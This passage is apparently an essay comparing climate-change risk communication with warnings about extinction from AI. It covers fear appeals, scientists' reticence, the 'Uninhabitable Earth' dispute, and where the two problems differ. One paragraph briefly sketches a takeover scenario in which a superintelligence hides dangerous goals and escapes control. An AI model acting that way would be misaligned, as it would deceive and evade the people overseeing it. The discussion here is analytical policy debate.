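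The warning was reasonable given the evidence NASA had, and it was only about what could happen, but critics still remembered it as a failed prediction. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told the researchers that scientists often expected climate change to be worse than they said in the IPCC's reports. People who kept quiet about extinction from AI have described a similar fear of ridicule.

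### Whether scientists neglect catastrophe

Scientists can estimate the likely outcome accurately without examining the worst one. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued in *Climate Endgame* that this had happened with climate change, and that researchers should ask whether it could cause societies worldwide to collapse or even drive humans extinct. They cited work showing that IPCC reports give less space to warming of 3°C or more than its probability warrants. Of 2,143 papers on climate and health, only 189 had a dedicated discussion of more extreme effects, such as famine or conflict. None of the 14 special reports the IPCC had published was about catastrophe.

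Kemp and colleagues blamed the culture of least drama, but also two more ordinary causes. Governments had agreed to try to limit warming to 1.5 or 2°C, so scientists studied those levels, and it is hard to model a disaster that spreads from harvests to banks to armies. They also argued that studying the worst case can be useful even if it never happens. In 1983, for example, research on "nuclear winter", the idea that smoke from burning cities would block out the sun, increased public support for disarmament.

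Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that scientists should study catastrophic climate outcomes but denied that scientists were neglecting them. By their count, the most extreme emissions scenarios, which many experts now consider implausible, made up about half of all scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent reports on climate impacts. They also warned that governments have done terrible things to prevent catastrophes that never came. Fear of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child policy.

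In their *Reply to Burgess et al*, Kemp and colleagues pointed out that studying a high-emissions scenario is not the same as studying catastrophe. A paper can assume rapid warming and examine only its effect on wheat yields. They added that a disaster could start at any of five stages, from emissions to the way societies respond. If each stage has a 99 percent chance of going safely, there is still about a 5 percent chance (1 − 0.99⁵) that at least one will go wrong.

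The 99 percent figure is an assumption, and with 99.9 percent the answer would be 0.5. The calculation also assumes that one failure is enough. Sceptics about extinction from AI usually assume instead that several things must all happen: someone builds superintelligence, it has dangerous goals, it hides them, it escapes, and nobody can stop it. If each of these five steps had an even chance, the chance of all five would be about 3 percent. Much of the disagreement about AI could be restated as a disagreement over which calculation is right.

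Burgess and colleagues' warning about overreaction also applies to AI. People who believe that everyone will die may accept almost any measure that promises to prevent it, and Yudkowsky's proposal to destroy illegal data centres by airstrike alarmed some readers for this reason. Kemp and colleagues replied that democracies need honest information about extreme risks, and that warnings of nuclear winter led to disarmament campaigns rather than dictatorship. Each side chose the precedent that suited it, and the historical record appears to contain examples of both outcomes. The danger of overreaction is therefore a reason to debate the remedies openly, but a poor reason not to study the risk.

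### "The Uninhabitable Earth"

In July 2017 New York magazine published a cover story by the journalist David Wallace-Wells about the possible worst-case effects of climate change, including famine, economic collapse and lethal heat. He wrote that without much more aggressive action, parts of the Earth would probably become close to uninhabitable by the end of the century. Axios (2017) wrote that the story had set the world of climate policy "buzzing", and some of the sharpest criticism came from climate scientists.

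More than a dozen scientists commented on the story for Science Feedback's *Scientists explain what New York Magazine article on “The Uninhabitable Earth” gets wrong* (2017). Richard Betts of Britain's Met Office called the idea of an uninhabitable Earth on anything like that timescale "pure hyperbole". Mann objected that Wallace-Wells had exaggerated the threat from frozen methane and misreported a correction to one set of satellite data as a sign that the planet was warming twice as fast as scientists had thought. He also said there was no need to overstate the evidence, particularly when doing so "feeds a paralyzing narrative of doom and hopelessness".

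Not everyone agreed. David Archer of the University of Chicago also found errors but thought the story's overall message belonged in the discussion people should be having. Alexis Berg of Harvard thought scientists did concentrate too much on middling outcomes, but wished Wallace-Wells had said plainly that he was describing the extreme end and how likely it was. Victor Venema of the University of Bonn said that the bigger the stakes, the smaller the acceptable risk, which is nearly the same rule as Price's "big bang, low bar".

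The scientists made two complaints. The first was that some statements were false, and within a week the magazine published an annotated version with its sources and several corrections. The second was that frightening people paralyses them. That is a claim about psychology, in which most of the scientists had no special expertise.

Opponents of climate policy soon used the dispute. According to Physics Today, the conservative writer Oren Cass cited Mann's criticism in an article that condemned the story as "disconnected from reality". Cass also mentioned a poll in which 39 percent of Americans saw at least even odds that global warming would make humans extinct, while only 6 percent thought warming was not happening. If the poll is right, a very large number of people can believe that extinction is coming without making it their main political concern, which makes the low priority voters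 give AI less surprising.

### What frightening messages do

Two small studies did much to persuade climate communicators that fear does not work. In *"Fear Won't Do It"* (2009), Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole asked small groups of people in Britain to discuss and sort pictures of climate change. Dramatic pictures made the subject seem important but left people feeling they could do little about it. Pictures of everyday measures, such as saving energy at home, made them feel more capable but did less to convince them the issue mattered. The researchers measured how people felt about the pictures and did not observe whether anyone later acted.

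In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer gave 97 students an article about global warming that ended with either dire consequences or possible solutions. Among students who strongly believed that the world is fair, the dire ending increased doubt that warming was real. Feinberg and Willer suggested that such people find it easier to reject the science than to accept that innocent children will suffer. The result appeared only in part of a small sample, so it needed testing on many more people.

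Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) ran a far larger test, reported in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*. They randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 short exercises or to a control group that read a passage of literature. One exercise was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. The researchers then measured people's belief in climate change, support for policies such as carbon taxes, and willingness to share a climate fact on social media. Participants could also do up to eight pages of tedious number-checking, and the researchers paid for a tree to be planted for each page completed.

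The gloomy message increased willingness to share by 12.1 percentage points, more than any other exercise. It also reduced the number of trees people planted, and it lowered support for climate policies among those who began with low or moderate belief in climate change. People who say that fear gets attention can therefore cite this study, as can those who say it discourages effort.

Fatigue may explain why some exercises reduced tree planting. Those exercises took the longest, and the number-checking came last, when tired participants may have wanted to finish. In an exploratory analysis, Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time and found that some exercises still reduced planting, but five others now appeared to increase it. The experiment doesn't establish whether despair contributed to the fall.

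The loss of support among doubters could be more relevant to AI. Participants in the study were already convinced about climate change, with an average belief score of 86 out of 100, whereas most people do not expect AI to kill everyone. A typical audience for a warning about AI may therefore be closer to the study's doubters. However, in an Oxford student's experiment with articles on AI catastrophe, the most frightening article also increased support for a pause the most, so there is no sign yet of the same backlash.

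Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, tested 17 exercises on 7,624 Americans. In the exercise that most increased their intention to act, people imagined themselves in a bad future caused by a failure to deal with climate change, but which could still be prevented. It made them angrier and more afraid. Mann, one of the researchers, had warned against a paralysing narrative of doom. The finding is compatible with his view, because the future that participants imagined was avoidable. But each exercise had only about 400 participants, and the researchers measured what people said they would do, rather than giving them a difficult task like the tree planting.

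Writing a letter for a child to read in the future increased policy support more than any other intervention in the 63-country experiment (by 2.6 points on a 100-point scale). In the American experiment, it increased both the intention to act and the willingness to share information. But writing the letter takes several minutes of effort, so a newspaper article about the same child might have a much weaker effect.

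#### The condition that people can do something

Public health researchers have long studied fear appeals, messages that try to persuade by describing a threat. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* summarises a popular theory, which holds that frightened people then ask whether the recommended action works and whether they can take it. If both answers are yes, they try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. If either answer is no, they try to control their fear by avoiding the message or deciding that it must be exaggerated.

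Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined the results of 127 papers, with more than 27,000 participants, in *Appealing to Fear*. On average, fear appeals modestly changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction. They worked better when the message told people what they could do. But the researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, even when the message lacked that information. This is evidence against the stronger claim that fear without a remedy makes things worse.

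Other specialists remain unpersuaded. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-long dispute in which opponents say that frightening messages provoke defensive reactions and work only in rare cases. Researchers also seldom measure what people do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear mostly improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found that a frightening flipchart made no difference to how many people had a tetanus vaccination.

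A warning about extinction from AI can easily meet half of the theory's condition, because almost anyone can sign a petition or write to a legislator. It is harder to believe that doing so will work when the outcome depends on a few companies and governments racing one another. Campaigners could point to cases where public pressure changed something, such as a law or a company's policy, instead of only asking for a signature.

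When Sinclair and colleagues told people how much various actions would reduce emissions, people came to think the actions were more effective but had no stronger intention to take them. People who imagined a bad future had stronger intentions to act but didn't think the actions were any more effective. Believing that an action works and wanting to take it appear to be partly separate, so a good warning may have to encourage both.

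### When people underestimate their own side

Research on climate change has found that people underestimate how many others support action, a misjudgement that could keep people silent about AI. In *Americans experience a false social reality* (2022), Gregg Sparkman and colleagues asked 6,119 Americans to estimate public support for climate policies. They guessed 37 to 43 percent, when actual support was 66 to 80 percent. Peter Andre and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap in a survey of about 130,000 people in 125 countries. Sixty-nine percent said they would give 1 percent of their income to fight climate change, but on average people thought that only 43 percent of others in their country would.

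Correcting this misjudgement did not have the benefits one would expect if it kept people from acting. In the 63-country experiment, telling participants how many others cared had no effect on belief, policy support or sharing. It also reduced tree planting, though this effect disappeared when the researchers adjusted for time. Sinclair and colleagues gave people statistics on what other Americans believed, and this did not increase their intention to act.

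The people who organised the one-sentence statement on extinction hoped to create "common knowledge" of experts' concern. The climate results give reason to doubt that publishing the share of the public that is concerned would have much effect. They are weaker evidence about experts and officials, who may have more to lose by speaking first and so more to gain from knowing that others agree. A member of parliament who learns that 60 colleagues share a worry can form an alliance with them, which is more than a participant in an online survey can do with a percentage.

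### Where the two problems differ

Several writers have urged people who worry about AI to learn from the climate movement. A graduate project at the University of Waterloo proposes borrowing its methods, such as finding messengers whom people trust. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, sees the same doom-laden language in both movements and argues that both problems need political will more than technical solutions. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay from the summer of 2026, a climate campaigner describes reading about AI safety for the first time and finding the debates strangely familiar, but acknowledges that the parallels break down in places. A lesson from the climate movement applies to AI only to the extent that the two problems share the features it relies on.

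Climate scientists have temperature records, satellite measurements of ice-sheet mass, and evidence of how the planet responded to past warming. Brysse and colleagues could look for bias in climate forecasts by comparing them with what later happened. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction that way, because if it came true, nobody would be left to make the comparison. Claims that AI experts understate or overstate the danger are therefore much harder to test than the same claims about climate scientists.

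Researchers can at least check forecasts of AI's capabilities. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, both the AI experts and the superforecasters gave AI less than a one in ten chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025. This looks like erring on the side of least drama about AI's abilities, but people who underestimated those abilities may still have judged its dangers correctly, or even overestimated them.

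Experts also agree far less about AI risk than about climate change. For years climate campaigners told the public that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. No similar claim about extinction from AI would be true, because researchers' estimates of the risk differ widely. A campaigner can accurately say that many experts think the risk deserves serious attention, but not that science has established its size.

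The Waterloo project pointed out that AI had no equivalent of the institutions that climate experts built over decades, such as the IPCC. Governments have since begun to build them, with an international report on AI safety led by Yoshua Bengio and a scientific panel at the United Nations. Such bodies may gain authority but also become more reluctant to draw dramatic conclusions. Brysse and colleagues found signs that scientists avoid such conclusions more when they write a joint assessment than they do individually. An AI panel could limit this by publishing the full range of its members' estimates alongside any agreed text.

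Climate change mostly worsens gradually, and people can see floods and heatwaves while there is still time to prevent worse ones. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative account of AI risk, harms also build up over years. In the decisive account, catastrophe comes with little or no such warning. A strategy of waiting for visible damage to convince the public therefore suits gradual harms but would fail for a decisive catastrophe.

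The fossil fuel and AI industries have also behaved differently. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argued that campaigns financed by fossil fuel companies spread doubt about climate science to delay regulation. Asterisk's *Merchants of Certainty* disputes that these campaigns were the central obstacle, and criticizes the argument for turning an old environmentalist idea, that uncertainty is a reason to act, into a form of denial. Either way, the public learned to suspect company-funded reassurance. With AI, much of the suspicion falls on warnings, because the companies building the technology have issued so many. Campaigners cannot accuse AI companies of hiding the danger when their chief executives signed a statement about it, though some of the same companies opposed laws meant to reduce it.

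Climate scientists and AI researchers also face different outside pressures. Brysse and colleagues knew of no case in which environmentalists had attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough, so outside criticism reinforced scientists' existing caution. In AI, sceptics call researchers alarmists, but Leahy and Alfour also accused people of cowardice for softening their warnings. It is therefore unsafe to assume that published estimates of AI risk are too low just because climate projections often were.

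Climate campaigners could also offer an alternative. A country that burns less coal can build wind and solar power, and every tonne of carbon it avoids helps a little. Dahlgren's view that AI is likewise a problem of willpower is hard to reconcile with Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Not building superintelligence would avoid the danger, but it would require a sacrifice that people who gave up coal never faced. As *Notes from the other existential risk* puts it, nobody ever claimed that fossil fuels would cure cancer. But billions of people cause carbon emissions, while only a handful of companies and perhaps twenty countries matter for advanced AI. Persuading them could be easier than changing how the whole world travels, heats its homes and eats.

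AI risk has been less politically divisive than climate change, but that difference may not last. In the late 1990s American Republicans and Democrats had similar opinions about global warming, and over the following decade they moved far apart. Concern about extinction from AI crossed party lines until recently, but liberals are now much more concerned than conservatives. Kemp and colleagues cite advice to climate communicators to avoid tying the subject to a wider political programme and to choose messengers whom the audience trusts. There may still be time to follow this advice for AI, and the 2025 statement that both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice signed was one attempt. Comparing AI with climate change could itself be divisive, since many conservatives would take it as a sign of the speaker's politics.

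### Which lessons carry over

*Notes from the other existential risk* argues most confidently that fear failed. It says that constant doomsday messages led to denial and helplessness, and that talk of daily life eventually persuaded people. The experiments do not support such a sweeping claim about fear, because gloomy messages did the most to get people to share information, and imagining a personal disaster did the most to strengthen their intention to act. The claim about daily life has better support, because Trippenbach and colleagues also found that messages about jobs and children did better than those about extinction. The essay adds a survey by Anthropic in which 64 percent of people worried about job losses and 27 percent about AI that turns against its makers. But campaigners should not necessarily drop a subject because fewer people worry about it, particularly if it is the reason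 they are campaigning.

Its advice about deadlines is sounder. Climate campaigners led the public to see the 1.5°C target as a single point of no return, although scientists had identified many thresholds at different temperatures. When the average temperature for a full year first passed 1.5°C, in 2024, the movement had to explain that all was not lost. The essay finds the same habit in arguments over when artificial general intelligence will arrive. If people are still alive in 2030, critics will quote Jacob Coxon's warning that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" as NASA's critics quoted the ozone warning, even though he only said "could". Someone who gives a date should also say how likely it is, and what they would expect to see beforehand if they were right.

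For years climate campaigners also treated preparing for a hotter world as a form of surrender. In 1992 Al Gore called the belief that people can adapt to almost anything "a kind of laziness", though he had changed his mind by 2008. The essay warns that people who work on AI safety may make the same mistake. It quotes researchers at GovAI, an AI policy institute, who argue that controlling what developers build becomes less practical as the number of developers grows, so societies must also learn to withstand the effects. That is good advice for fraud, cyberattacks and even engineered diseases, where better defences limit the damage, but it cannot apply to human extinction because nobody would be left to adapt.

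The essay's optimism about China is harder to apply to AI. China resisted binding climate targets and helped wreck the 2009 Copenhagen summit, yet it now makes more than 80 percent of the world's solar panels. The essay concludes that writing off a country as a permanent opponent is a mistake. But China could profit from selling solar panels, which also helped the climate. A country that slows down its AI development gives up an advantage and has to trust its rivals to do the same. Arms control is probably a closer precedent than clean energy.

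Many climate campaigners expected that a big enough disaster would force governments to act, but that never quite happened. The essay cites Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and the floods in Pakistan in 2022, after which news coverage moved on. To explain this, it draws on the writer Roman Krznaric, who thinks rapid change needs a crisis, a disruptive movement and a set of ideas ready to replace the old ones. By this account, the July break-in at Hugging Face was AI's crisis, and there were plenty of policy proposals, but there was no broad movement to keep up the pressure.

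Events since then have tested that prediction without settling it. Coxon's resignation brought the subject back into the news within two months, and members of Congress responded with several bills. That response was faster than most floods have produced, and the politicians were reacting to insiders rather than to a mass movement. None of the bills has become law, however, which fits the advice in Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* that people who worry about AI should work patiently, over the long term, to build organisations and relationships with people in power. The climate movement had decades to do that, but anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years has to decide how much of this they can do in that time.
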